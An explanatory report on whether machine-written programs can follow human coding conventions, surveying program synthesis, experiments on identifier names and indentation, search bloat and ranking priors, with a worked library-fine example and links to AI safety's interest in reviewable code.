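# Can machine-written programs follow human coding conventions so that people can review and maintain them?

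## What are coding conventions, and why ask machine-written programs to follow them?

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from a specification, a statement of what the program must do. The program may come from a search through candidates, a learned model, or both. In the oldest form of the problem, the specification is a formula. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes it as a formal statement in a suitable logic, and the main difficulty as finding a program that satisfies it in a vast space of possible programs. According to *Program Synthesis using Natural Language* (2015), this form never spread widely, partly because it is often hard to check automatically that a program satisfies the formula. Systems that take a few examples of inputs and outputs found many more users. Today the specification is more often a paragraph of ordinary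 English with some tests, and the synthesiser is a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs tools and edits a codebase over many steps.

Coding conventions are shared habits of writing code that don't change what the program does, such as how far to indent a line or how to name a variable. They exist for the people who read code, mostly for one of three jobs. In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. In an audit, someone, often from outside the team, goes systematically through existing code looking for security flaws or broken rules. Maintenance is all the work on a program after its first version runs, including repairs, adaptations and extensions. It is by far the largest of the three, and *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that it takes up 80%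 of developers' time.

### Why a specification leaves the program open

Suppose a user wants a program that turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3 and the list 5, 4 into 4, 5. Sorting and reversing the list both do this. *Learning functional programs with function invention and reuse* (2020) uses this case to show how one more example can distinguish between them. If the user adds that 1, 3, 2 must not become 2, 3, 1, that rules out reversing.

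Real tasks leave far more candidate programs. FlashFill is the Excel feature that completes a column from a few worked cells. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) reports that in a small language like FlashFill's, up to 10<sup>20</sup> programs may satisfy a specification of one to three examples. Knowing the length of the right program does not help much. In the 14 Scala synthesis tasks in *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), hundreds or thousands of programs of exactly the target's length typically matched the user's first examples. Pu, Ellis and colleagues call the problem "radically ill-posed" in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020).

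A synthesiser therefore needs a rule for ranking candidate programs as well as a way to find them. The classic rule is to prefer simple programs, such as those with the fewest functions. Drawing many programs from a large language model implicitly ranks them by how natural they are in its training data, as *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) points out. People wrote most of the code in that data, so this ranking helps language models follow human conventions. But those are the conventions of public code in general, and a particular team's may differ.

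Extra examples and tests constrain a program's behaviour but not its text. Infinitely many programs can satisfy even a complete specification, one that fixes the output for every possible input, because anyone can add a line that has no effect or compute the same result in more steps. These programs are all functionally correct, meaning that they meet the specification, so choosing among them requires another criterion, such as convention.

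### One function written twice

Take a library that fines borrowers 25 cents for each day a book is late, after three days' grace, up to a maximum of 10 dollars. The tests are these: 0 and 3 days late cost nothing, 4 days cost 25 cents, 10 days cost 175, and 60 days cost 1,000. An unguided search might stop at this Python function:

```python
def f(a):
    return sorted([0, 25 * a - 75, 1000])[1]
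```

A programmer following common conventions would write something closer to this:

```python
GRACE_DAYS = 3
CENTS_PER_DAY = 25
MAX_FINE_CENTS = 1000


def late_fine_cents(days_late):
    """Return the fine, in cents, for a book returned late."""
    chargeable_days = max(days_late - GRACE_DAYS, 0)
    return min(chargeable_days * CENTS_PER_DAY, MAX_FINE_CENTS)
```

For every whole number of days the two functions return the same amount. A ranking rule that favours short programs would pick `f`.

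Before reviewing `f`, a person must work out what it does. The expression sorts three numbers and takes the middle one, a roundabout way to keep a value between 0 and 1,000. The reviewer has to guess that 75 is the three days of grace multiplied by the daily rate, because neither the 3 nor the word "grace" appears anywhere. Whether the result is in cents or dollars depends on what the calling code does with it. A patient reader can work all this out for two lines, but doing so for two thousand such lines would be most of the work of reviewing them.

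A reviewer of `late_fine_cents` can check each of the three constants against the library's published rules, and the name includes the unit. More usefully, the line that computes `chargeable_days` shows a policy decision: the three days of grace stay free however late the book comes back. The library may have intended instead that a borrower who overruns the grace period owes for every day since the due date. Tests written by someone who had misread the policy in the same way would not reveal the mistake, but a librarian who knows a little Python could find it on that line.

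The conventional version is also easier to maintain. If the library raises its rate to 30 cents, someone changes one number. In `f`, someone might change the 25 to 30 but leave the 75 alone, and a book three days late would then cost 15 cents when it should cost nothing. The test for three days would catch this mistake if somebody runs it.

Familiar-looking code could also hide errors. The word "grace" has no meaning in Python, so a program that used `GRACE_DAYS` in the wrong place would still run. A hurried reviewer might trust that name and skip the arithmetic, but would have no reason to trust a name like `f`. A toy example cannot show whether familiar-looking code hides errors more often than it exposes them.

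### The layers of convention

Coding conventions are habits that vary in how fully people have written them down and how far tools can enforce them. The two most important kinds of tool are formatters, which automatically rewrite the layout of code, and linters, which inspect code without running it and report places that break a rule.

| Layer | In the library example | Where people record it | What a rule-based tool can do |
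|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Indentation, blank lines, line length | Style guides | Nearly everything: a formatter fixes it |
| Naming | Capitals for constants; the words "chargeable days" | Style guides for the form, rarely for the choice of words | Check the form of a name, not its sense |
| Language idiom | `max(…, 0)` in place of a sorted list | Partly in guides, mostly in other people's code | Catch the patterns for which someone has written a rule |
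| Division into functions and modules | One function for the fine, with the policy numbers outside it | General advice | Enforce crude limits, such as the length of a function |
| A project's own habits | Money always in whole cents | Sometimes a contributors' guide, often nowhere | Little, unless the team writes its own rule |

Allamanis and colleagues define a coding convention more narrowly, as "a syntactic restriction not imposed by a programming language's grammar", and focus on names and formatting. They also draw a distinction, which applies to all five layers, between "laws", which a team states and enforces, and "mores", which are common practices that develop unannounced. Mores are hard to turn into a fixed set of rules, so a rule-based formatter cannot enforce them, and Allamanis and colleagues note that programmers also have trouble following all of them. A team has no habit on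 some points, such as whether a pair of empty braces should contain a space.

Written coding conventions are numerous and scattered. In *Still Manual?*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) counted 1,066 coding-standard projects created between 2009 and 2024 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) found 1,551 rules across five Python linters, tools that check code automatically. The rules cover errors as well as style. About 56% of them exist in only one of the five linters, and none exists in all five. Knowing that code passes a linter therefore tells you little unless you also know which linter was used and with which settings.

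Turning a written standard into those settings takes substantial work. Zhang and colleagues cite a sentence in Google's Java style guide that contains two separate rules: documentation tags must appear in a certain order, and none may have an empty description. They also identified 90 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow from people struggling to make a linter match a standard. In 40 of these, the person could not tell whether the tool supported the rule, and in the other 50, they could not find the right setting. Zhang and colleagues built an automatic translator that uses a language model, and it scores close to 70% on choosing the correct settings.

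Naming conventions show the limits of mechanical checking most clearly. Under Google's Java guide, each word after the first in a method name begins with a capital. Checkstyle, a widely used Java linter, accepts `checkperfectsquare` because a rule about letter patterns cannot locate the boundaries between English words. It also accepts a class called `SimPle`. Dodor and Lopes (2025), in *Checkstyle+*, use these examples to argue for giving nine rules on naming and documentation to a language model and leaving the rest to the ordinary linter. Of the violations their chosen model reported, 99% were real, and it found 81% of those present. They kept the linter for layout because earlier work had found language models unreliable on simple matters such as indentation and white space. Software can therefore check more conventions than before, but the language model is sometimes wrong and may answer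 differently on a second run.

Human reviewers put effort into the conventions that tools miss. In February 2014 a Microsoft developer submitted a C# class that worked correctly. A colleague objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` conveyed too little and that one line was much too long, and the committed version used `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Allamanis and colleagues found feedback about conventions in roughly a third of the code reviews they examined, and suggestions about naming in almost a quarter. These figures show that programmers care about conventions, but not whether they are right to. A reviewer who is discussing names has less attention left for what the code does.

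Layout can matter for safety too. Allamanis and colleagues cite Apple's failure in 2014 to check security certificates properly. A programmer had left a duplicated line in the code, indented as if it depended on the condition above it. The line ran regardless of that condition, so the program skipped the check every time.

### The safety argument, step by step

The case for conventional code as a safety measure depends on four claims, each of which can be tested and could turn out to be false.

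1. *People can inspect source code in a way that they cannot inspect a neural network's weights.* A program is text in a language with defined rules, and a reader can trace by hand what `late_fine_cents` returns for a book ten days late. A large network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that have no names and no individual meaning. When a machine hands over a program instead of acting directly, people gain something to check before anything happens. The test is whether people with the source predict a program's behaviour better than people who see only its outputs. One would expect the advantage to shrink for very long programs, and for programs that themselves call a language model.

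2. *Inspection needs a reader who understands the code.* This sounds too obvious to test, but it contains an assumption that somebody is reading. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) judges it unlikely that all AI-generated code now gets a thorough human review, given the volume. Among its cases are two faults that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, introduced into well-known open-source projects: a weakness that could let an attacker run commands, and undefined variables that caused an error when the program ran. Here the useful evidence is what reviewers open, how long they spend on it, and how many known faults they find.

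3. *Understanding depends on shared habits.* An experienced programmer recognises `max(…, 0)` at a glance and has to puzzle over the sorted list. If that holds generally, readers given the same program in two styles should answer questions about it faster or more accurately in the conventional one. Experimenters can measure this directly. They can also find out which layers of convention carry the effect, and it need not be the ones that formatters enforce.

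4. *Conventional code therefore makes errors easier to find and correct.* The "therefore" is the weakest point. Following what a program does is a different task from noticing that it does the wrong thing, and a familiar surface may lower a reader's guard. The direct test is to plant the same fault in both versions, then count how many reviewers find it and how many repair it without breaking something else.

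A sceptic can accept all four claims and still doubt the conclusion, arguing that tests, summaries or machine-checked proofs would do the job better than any reader.

### Where the idea stands in AI safety writing

Writers on AI safety have long asked for inspectable systems, mostly without discussing how code looks. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) is a catalogue of research topics that Richard Mallah wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Under "Monitoring", it states that transparency and interpretability can to a degree help people understand what an agent is doing, why, and which alternatives it has considered. It distinguishes "whitebox" algorithms, which people can examine from within, from "blackbox" systems, whose individual decisions are inscrutable by definition and which an operator can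 understand only coarsely, for instance by learning which inputs counted most.

Two other entries are relevant to readable code. One is about how much to report to people so that they are "adequately informed but not overwhelmed", and when a fuller explanation is worth some loss of accuracy. The other is a warning that explanations can be gamed once a system offers them. The monitoring section does not mention program synthesis, source-code style or coding conventions. Readable programs would fit under its whitebox heading, but that is an inference from the catalogue, which does not propose them.

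Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, come much closer. They set out to connect software engineering research with long-term AI safety research, two fields with little prior contact. Of 7,744 papers in their corpus from four leading software engineering conferences, only 4 cited any of 44 foundational works on long-term AI safety. Citations are a rough proxy, as they acknowledge, since much work on robustness has a safety motive but cites none of the 44.

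Their first conjecture is that machines will write most software, which they think raises three problems. The first is getting reliable signs of uncertainty from code generators and supporting auditing. They observe that a generator that is 99% likely to be right will probably fail within a few hundred tries, and that an error that deletes a directory's files is far worse than one that miscounts them. The second is producing faithful summaries, because people may be unable to review every line. The third is provenance, a record of which tool produced a piece of code, under what instructions, and how somebody audited it.

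Gros and colleagues explain why the question matters, though they do not propose that machines write in a human style. They argue that careful human authors currently guard against problems the tests miss, and that this protection is lost when a machine writes the program. They also warn against treating better scores on functional correctness as progress in safety, because such scores measure capability.

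When they wrote, they had Google's figure from 2022, when AI wrote about 3% of the company's new internal code. By October 2024 the share was above a quarter, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a Google announcement from April, puts it at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result. The conjecture has therefore already come true at Google, though these are the company's own figures, and "approving" may mean anything from close study to a glance. Estimates from outside the companies are older and lower. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and ran it on 80 million contributions to GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29–30% of the functions from contributors in the United States at the end of 2024.

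It has also become harder to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that some agents work through labelled accounts or sign their changes, but many others modify code under the developer's own identity and leave no marker. Machine-written code that matched a team's habits perfectly would be easier to read, but it would also be harder to identify, because classifiers rely on differences between machine-written and human-written functions.

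## Do naming, layout and familiar structure help people understand code?

Since at least 1974, researchers have tested whether people understand a program faster or more accurately when it follows conventions they share. Most compare the same program in two styles, so any difference in performance comes from the style or from chance. Some researchers ask people what a program prints, some ask what it is for, and others ask people to find a fault, which is the task closest to a reviewer's job.

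### What experts lose when a program breaks the rules

Soloway and Ehrlich suggested in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984) that expert programmers use two kinds of knowledge. "Plans" are stock code fragments for common jobs, such as keeping a running total or finding the largest number in a list. "Rules of discourse" are conventions for combining plans into a program, such as giving a variable a name that matches its job. If experts read code by recognising plans, they should lose much of their advantage over novices when a program works but breaks these rules.

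Soloway and Ehrlich gave novice and advanced programmers short programs with a piece missing and asked them to fill it in. One program finds the largest of ten numbers and stores it in a variable called `Max`. An unconventional version finds the smallest number but still calls the variable `Max`, and the main clue is that the variable starts at a million instead of at zero. Someone who relies on the name will wrongly fill in "greater than". The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on the conventional programs, but lost most of that lead on the unconventional ones.

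Part of an expert's skill at reading code is therefore knowledge of other people's habits, which helps less with code that ignores them. But a variable called `Max` that holds the minimum is misleading as well as unusual, while the one-line function `f` that calculates fines in the library example is only opaque. Experts may cope better with opaque code, because nothing in it suggests a wrong meaning.

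### Full words, abbreviations and single letters

Many functions have no comments, so people must rely mostly on names to work out what the functions are for, as Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues point out in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*. In *What's in a Name?* (2006), the same researchers asked more than 100 programmers to describe what twelve functions did, using single letters, abbreviations or full words as variable names. Full words led to the best descriptions, but the difference between full words and abbreviations was often too small to rule out chance.

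Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt used a task closer to code review in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017). They gave 72 professional C# developers three 15-line functions, each with one logic error. Each developer saw one function whose names were full words such as `request`, one with abbreviations such as `rqs`, and one with single letters in alphabetical order. A comment at the top of each function explained its purpose and, in the shortened versions, what each name stood for.

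The developers found 0.78 faults a minute with full words, against 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, so full words made them about 19% faster. The typical time fell from about 100 seconds to 84. The standardised effect was 0.32, conventionally small to medium, meaning the average gain was about a third as large as the usual variation in gains between developers. The same developers also looked for missing brackets and semicolons in three other functions, where the names made no significant difference. This suggests that full words helped by carrying meaning rather than by being easier to scan.

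The experiment measured speed only among developers who found a fault within three attempts. Hofmeister and colleagues told the developers that every function contained a fault, whereas a reviewer normally doesn't know whether there is one. The researchers suspect that good names would help even more when the reviewer doesn't know, but they did not test this.

Hofmeister and colleagues found that abbreviations did as badly as single letters, although Lawrie and colleagues had found that they did nearly as well as full words. The results probably differ because the experimenters shortened the names differently. Hofmeister and colleagues mostly kept the first three consonants, while Lawrie and colleagues turned `isPrimeNumber` into `isPriNum`, in which most people can still see the original words.

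In *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, Wilson (2021) compared this result with two others from 2017. Scanniello and colleagues found no difference in effort or efficiency between abbreviated and full names. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues found that single-letter names did not harm comprehension. Wilson concluded that a 19% difference is probably too small to worry about.

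These results may conflict less than they seem to. Beniamini and colleagues also collected variable names from 1,000 popular GitHub projects in five languages, and found that programmers widely use several single letters besides the loop counter `i`. Readers can infer something from a letter with a customary use, but not from letters assigned in alphabetical order, such as `e` for the fifth variable. A 19% difference also matters more to someone who reviews code all day than to someone choosing names for a private script.

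The benefit can be much larger when readers have no other clues to what the code does. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, also from 2017, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine developers at an Israeli technology company to explain six functions from widely used Java libraries. They removed the comments and hid each function's name. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others first saw letters in their place and received the real names in stages.

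In three of the six functions, the developers with real names were significantly faster. They took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a function that reverses part of an array, while those who began with letters took 7 to 19 minutes. For a function that looks for the first match among several pieces of text, the times were 2 to 7 minutes against 12.5 to 22. These figures probably understate the difference, because most of the slower group found the answer only after some real names had appeared. But the study had only nine participants, all men from one division of one company.

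The reversing function stops just before its end position, as a `- 1` in the code shows. Everyone who began with letters as names missed this until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`. One said afterwards that he had seen the `- 1` from the start but "did not treat it right". Mistakes about whether a range includes its last item are a common kind of bug, and here a good name drew attention to the place where one could occur.

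Avidan and Feitelson also asked developers which names had helped most. In 79% of cases, they chose the names of parameters (the inputs listed in a function's first line) over those of variables inside the function. A machine that can name only some things well should probably start with the parameters.

### Why experiments on indentation disagree

Indentation shows which lines belong to a loop or a condition. Almost every programmer uses it, yet for decades the evidence that it helps was poor. *Indentation in Source Code*, by Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, lists 12 experiments published between 1974 and 2019. Four found a benefit, seven found none, and one was unclear.

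The best-known early result on indentation comes from Miara, Musselman and colleagues in *Program Indentation and Comprehensibility* (1983). Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues tried to replicate it with modern code and an eye tracker in *Indentation* (2019), but could not. In 2023, Morzeck and colleagues found a very large effect of indentation in their own trial.

| Experiment | People | Code | Task | Result |
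|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miara and colleagues | 86 students, from novices to experienced programmers | One Pascal program of 102 statements | A quiz marked out of 10 | Novices scored 6.0 with two spaces and 4.5 with none; experts 7.5 and 6.3 |
| Bauer and colleagues | 22 people, mostly students | Four Java programs of 17 lines | Work out what the program prints | 77% correct with four spaces and 73% with none; no significant difference |
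| Morzeck and colleagues | 10 students and 10 professionals | Twelve Java programs, each with 48 lines of code, mostly nested conditions | Work out what the program prints | 48 seconds on average with indentation, 134 without |

The negative result is weak evidence that indentation doesn't help. Bauer and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 304 participants to detect a small effect reliably, but they recruited 39 and had to discard the data from 17 of them because of a software fault. Their programs were also short enough to fit on one screen, and each had only a couple of blocks.

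People in the 2023 trial repeatedly had to find where blocks of code ended. A reader who sees that a condition is false can skip the code that depends on it, but must first work out where that code ends. Without indentation, people took 3.7 times as long on programs with long stretches to skip and 2.4 times as long on programs with nothing to skip. Morzeck and colleagues expect a smaller effect in industrial code, where names and algorithms also take up the reader's time.

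A follow-up with 27 participants used computer-generated programs, so nobody could have picked examples that favoured indentation. Participants again took about twice as long with unindented code, and they gave wrong answers 17% of the time, compared with 3% for indented code.

The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) points out that an experiment on indentation needs a task that depends on the program's block structure. If it uses another task and finds no effect, indentation may still help people navigate the code. People do want to see the block structure. In the 1983 experiment, 50% of the novices and 62% of the experts given an unindented listing spent much of their 20 minutes marking off the blocks by hand.

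Few of these experiments asked people to look for faults. Morzeck and colleagues describe one by Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in which 88 first-year students searched about 100 lines of Java for functional defects. Students whose copy had faulty indentation found 25% fewer defects. This experiment comes closest to testing whether layout helps a reviewer, but the statistical effect was small, and Albayrak and Davenport did not publish the code or say which defects the students missed.

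There is much less evidence that the finer points of layout help. Miara and colleagues compared code in which the lines inside a block were level with the words that open and close it with code in which they were indented one step further. The average score was 5.6 for both. Morzeck and colleagues found that optional brackets around blocks made no significant difference, on average, to the time people took.

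People's opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. Participants in the 2023 trial rated the programs with brackets as less demanding but were no faster with them. Participants in the 1983 study rated six-space indentation the easiest to use but scored best with two spaces. A convention can feel helpful without improving understanding, so surveys of what programmers find readable call for caution.

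### Constructions that people misread

Some conventions discourage code that a language permits. In C, for example, `013` means eleven, because a leading zero marks a number written in base eight. Gopstein and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, collected small patterns like this from programs known to be confusing and called them "atoms of confusion". They showed 73 programmers tiny programs with these patterns and equivalent programs without them. The programmers misjudged what a program would do significantly more often when it contained the patterns.

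Misreading code is more worrying than reading it slowly, because someone who misreads `013` has no reason to look again. Conventional code can also be confusing. Gopstein and colleagues found that large, popular projects use some of these patterns and that some style guides recommend them, so a machine that copied common practice would copy confusing habits along with useful ones.

Programmers also disagree about whether to break a long calculation into named steps, as `late_fine_cents` does with `chargeable_days`. *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 113 people each read six mathematical functions and suggested a name for each. Each function appeared at random as one compound expression, as steps with meaningless names, or as steps with meaningful names. Steps with meaningful names were significantly easier to understand than the compound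 expression for only one function, the one people found hardest. Steps with meaningless names seemed to make two of the functions slightly harder to understand. Splitting up a calculation is therefore not guaranteed to help, and a tool that did it automatically would need to find good names for the steps.

Following a style rule can also speed up reading of the lines it affects but slow down reading of the whole program. *Assessing Python Style Guides* (2024) used an eye tracker to compare how novices read code that did or did not follow PEP 8, Python's official style guide. When the code followed one of the rules, they spent about 9% less time on the affected lines but about 17% more time on the whole program. Timing only the affected lines would have missed the overall slowdown.

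### Convention or familiarity?

A convention might help people understand code because of its design, or only because they are used to it. If the design is what helps, one good style will suit everybody. But if people are helped by familiarity, a program synthesiser has to be built to follow the habits of those who will read its code, though an unusual but consistent style might work just as well once they got used to it.

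Comparing novices with experts gives some evidence of whether familiarity matters, since experts have had longer to absorb the conventions. Soloway and Ehrlich's result suggests that it does, because experts' performance fell more than novices' when a program broke the rules. For indentation, however, experience made no clear difference. In the 1983 study, two-space indentation raised novices' scores by about 1.5 points and experts' by about 1.2, with no significant difference between the groups. Students and professionals also performed alike in the 2023 trial. In the 27-person follow-up, the professionals made the fewest errors on indented code and the most on unindented code, as one would expect if long habit had made them dependent on indentation, but the evidence for that difference was not strong.

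None of these comparisons includes people who had never seen the convention. Even the novices in the 1983 study had learned Pascal from indented textbooks, in a course that required them to indent. A cleaner test would be to teach two groups of beginners different conventions, wait a few months, and have both groups read both styles.

Until someone does that, the best guide is to ask what information a convention gives the reader. Indentation shows where a block ends, which takes longer to find from the language's punctuation alone. Other displays could also show this, such as a 1978 proposal, described by Miara and colleagues, to draw lines on the printed program connecting the start of each block to its end. Programmers can understand a full-word name from ordinary language, which they knew before they learned to program. They understand the `i` in a loop only because they have seen it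 many times.

Many other rules are more purely customary, because a team has to pick something and the alternatives are about equally good. Agreement may still be useful for reasons unrelated to comprehension. For example, if everyone formats code the same way, a comparison of two versions shows only the lines whose behaviour might have changed. Layout rules are also the easiest for machine-written code to follow, because a formatter can impose any layout after the program is finished, although it can't choose accurate names.

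### A name is a claim, and it may be false

A programmer who names a number `GRACE_DAYS` is claiming what the number is for, and nothing checks that claim. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the general problem in 1976 in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. His colleagues gave parts of their programs names like `UNDERSTAND` and `GOAL`, then naturally assumed that the programs understood things and had goals. McDermott proposed calling the main loop something like `G0034` instead, and seeing whether they could still persuade anyone that it implemented understanding.

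The same question came up on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in a debate over whether systems built from symbols and rules are more interpretable than deep learning. One participant was hopeful about machines that learn models resembling traditional programs, because researchers design the building blocks of such models to make sense to people. He said game engines and epidemic simulators are huge symbolic models but still far more interpretable than neural ones. A sceptic agreed that a small model, such as one of handwritten characters, could be interpretable in this way, but doubted that larger models would be. The sceptic asked who would attach accurate English labels to the millions of parts in a machine-built model of the whole world. Without those labels, the model might be no more readable than `f`, and it would be far longer.

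Misleading names can make code harder to understand than meaningless ones, as Avidan and Feitelson found by accident. They had chosen six functions from respected libraries without noticing that three had poor variable names. One of these functions replaces individual characters in a piece of text, so that every "a" might become "x" and every "b" become "y". Its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, but their declared type is text, which suggests that the function searches for a whole phrase and replaces it with another. Three of the four developers who saw the original names said within minutes that the purpose was clear from the parameters alone. One of them corrected himself after examining the code, but the other two kept the wrong answer. All the developers who started with letters in place of the names got it right.

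Another function shortens text by replacing its middle. It has a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string", but the variable holds a number. Among the developers who saw that name from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Those who first saw letters instead of names took about as long, and all of them succeeded.

These results support McDermott's warning that a bad name can be worse than a meaningless one. Accurate names still saved people several minutes per function in the same experiment, so the results are not a case for meaningless names. The groups were also very small, and the developers who began with letters did eventually see the misleading names. They may have been protected because they had already worked through the logic by then. This suggests a check close to McDermott's own, in which a reviewer replaces the names in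 a critical function with letters, asks someone what the function does, and compares the answer with what the original names suggested.

Meaningful names also help reviewers notice mistakes, because the code can conflict with what the names mean. Hofmeister and colleagues give the example of a login function that should compare the typed password with the stored password but mistakenly compares it with the stored username. With full names, the faulty line is `password == user`, and the mistake is hard to miss. With abbreviated names, it is `p == u1`, which looks no more wrong than the code around it. Without meaningful names, a reviewer has nothing in the program to check its logic against and needs to get the whole specification from elsewhere.

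Names could expose more faults than they conceal, or fewer, depending on how often people check them against the code. The experiments on faults used accurate names, and the experiment with misleading names contained no planted faults. Nobody has yet given reviewers faulty code whose names describe what it was supposed to do. Machine-written code could easily have this mismatch, since a model can take its names from the request and still get the logic wrong.

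## How was readable code sought in program synthesis before large language models?

Before large language models, most program synthesisers worked by search. The programs they found could be hard to read, either because they contained a lot of code that did nothing or because they were so compressed that a reader could not see why they worked.

### Surplus code and code that is too clever

The surplus comes mainly from genetic programming. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes this method as keeping a pool of candidate programs and repeatedly modifying it by crossover, which swaps fragments between two programs, and mutation, which changes a fragment at random. Programs that do well on the tests supply most of the material for the next round.

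A search of this kind might arrive at the following version of the library fine:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 25 * a - 75 + (a - a) * 1000
    return sorted([0, min(b, b + 7), 1000 + 0 * a])[1]
```

The program returns the right amount for every number of days, but `(a - a) * 1000` and `0 * a` are always zero, and `min(b, b + 7)` is always `b`. A programmer would delete all three, but the search doesn't favor programs without them because the tests pass either way.

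Code like this tends to build up over the generations, and researchers call the result bloat. One common explanation is that inert code protects a program. Most random changes do damage, so a program is more likely to have working descendants if many of its fragments don't affect what it does. Another is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that moves at random among equally good programs tends towards longer ones. Whatever the cause, a reviewer has to check every fragment to find out whether it matters, including whether the 7 stands for the days in a week.

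Superoptimisers go wrong in the other direction. They search for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. Massalin's superoptimiser of 1987, which gave the technique its name, found a four-instruction routine for the sign of a number, which is −1, 0 or 1. A programmer would normally compare the number with zero and branch. Massalin's routine does neither. It uses two storage slots, called registers, and the carry flag, a single bit that records overflow from the last operation:

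1. Add the number to itself. This pushes its sign bit into the carry flag, which becomes 1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract the second register from itself, then subtract the carry. The second register now holds −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled number and subtract the carry. This leaves the carry flag at 1 unless the original number was zero.
4. Add the second register to itself, then add the carry. A negative number gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, a positive one gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and zero gives 0.

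Every instruction is necessary, but the code is hard to read because no step corresponds to an idea such as "is it negative?". The expression `sorted([0, 25 * a - 75, 1000])[1]` has a milder form of this problem.

### Limiting what the search can write

One remedy is to keep the search away from strange programs. *Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation* (Murali, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes two common ways to do this. Researchers either confine the search to a narrow special-purpose language or give it a sketch, a partial program that a person has written with holes in it.

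Spreadsheet synthesis took the first route. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) designed a small language for manipulating text, with restricted forms of loops, conditionals and regular expressions (patterns that match text). The language can express many tasks that spreadsheet users struggle with, and searching for a program that fits the user's examples takes a fraction of a second on various benchmark examples.

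A small language helps readers most when each of its pieces means something to them. Chaudhuri describes a system called NEAR that wrote a program to recognise when two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. The program's building blocks select measurements such as the distance between the mice. One can read the program as a rule: if the mice are close together, they are sniffing, and otherwise they are sniffing if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy was 0.87, slightly below the 0.89 of a neural network. A biologist could follow the program's structure but might not be able to tell whether its fitted numbers, such as .0217 and −.2785, were right.

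Designing such a language takes expertise. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, point out that leaving out a key building block can make hard tasks unsolvable, while including too many makes the search intractable. As a result, the languages were often tiny. DeepCoder's language, as Murali and colleagues describe it, handled only integers and lists of integers and had 15 library functions.

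With a sketch, a person decides the structure and the machine fills in the details. For the library fine, a librarian's programmer might write this, with `??` for each hole:

```python
def late_fine_cents(days_late):
    chargeable_days = max(days_late - ??, 0)
    return min(chargeable_days * ??, ??)
```

If the holes take whole numbers, the library's tests determine all three. Three days late must cost nothing and four days must cost 25 cents, so the first hole is 3 and the second is 25. Sixty days late would then cost 1,425 cents, but the test requires 1,000, so the last hole is 1,000. The result is readable because a person wrote everything a reader relies on, including the names. The drawback is that the programmer has therefore done most of the work, and has already made the policy decision about the grace period that a reviewer would want to check.

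### Ranking candidates by size or by habit

Grand and colleagues give the usual objective for ranking candidate programs, which in words is:

score(program) = log₂ P(tests | program) + log₂ P(program | language)

The first term is 0 if the program passes every test and minus infinity if it fails any, which rules out failing programs. The second term is the prior, which measures how plausible the program is before considering the tests. In the simplest version, each building block has a probability, and the program's probability is their product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so every extra block lowers the score. The total reduction, measured in bits, is the program's description length.

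Suppose a toy language has 16 building blocks: `min`, `max`, `middle`, `if`, "less than", the four arithmetic operations, the input `a`, and the numbers 0, 1, 3, 25, 75 and 1,000. If all are equally likely, each has probability 1/16 and costs 4 bits. Two candidates for the library fine are:

- **A:** `middle(0, 25 * a - 75, 1000)`, which uses eight blocks
- **B:** `min(max(a - 3, 0) * 25, 1000)`, which uses nine blocks

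Both pass the tests, so only the prior separates them. A costs 32 bits and B costs 36, so A ranks first.

Now suppose the probabilities come from counting what programmers write. `min` and `max` are common, so they rise to 1/8, or 3 bits each, while `middle` is rare and falls to 1/256, or 8 bits. The rest of the probability that `min` and `max` gain comes from the division and `if` blocks, which neither program uses. Everything else stays at 4 bits.

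| Ranking | Cost of A | Cost of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks equally likely | 8 × 4 = 32 bits | 9 × 4 = 36 bits | A |
| Weights from human habits | 8 + 7 × 4 = 36 bits | 2 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 34 bits | B |

The size penalty alone favors the odd program, while weights based on habit favor the other one. A size penalty removes bloat such as `(a - a) * 1000`, but it also removes steps that explain the program. Defining `GRACE_DAYS` or `chargeable_days` separately makes the program longer without helping it pass any test, so neither ranking would produce the version that a librarian could check.

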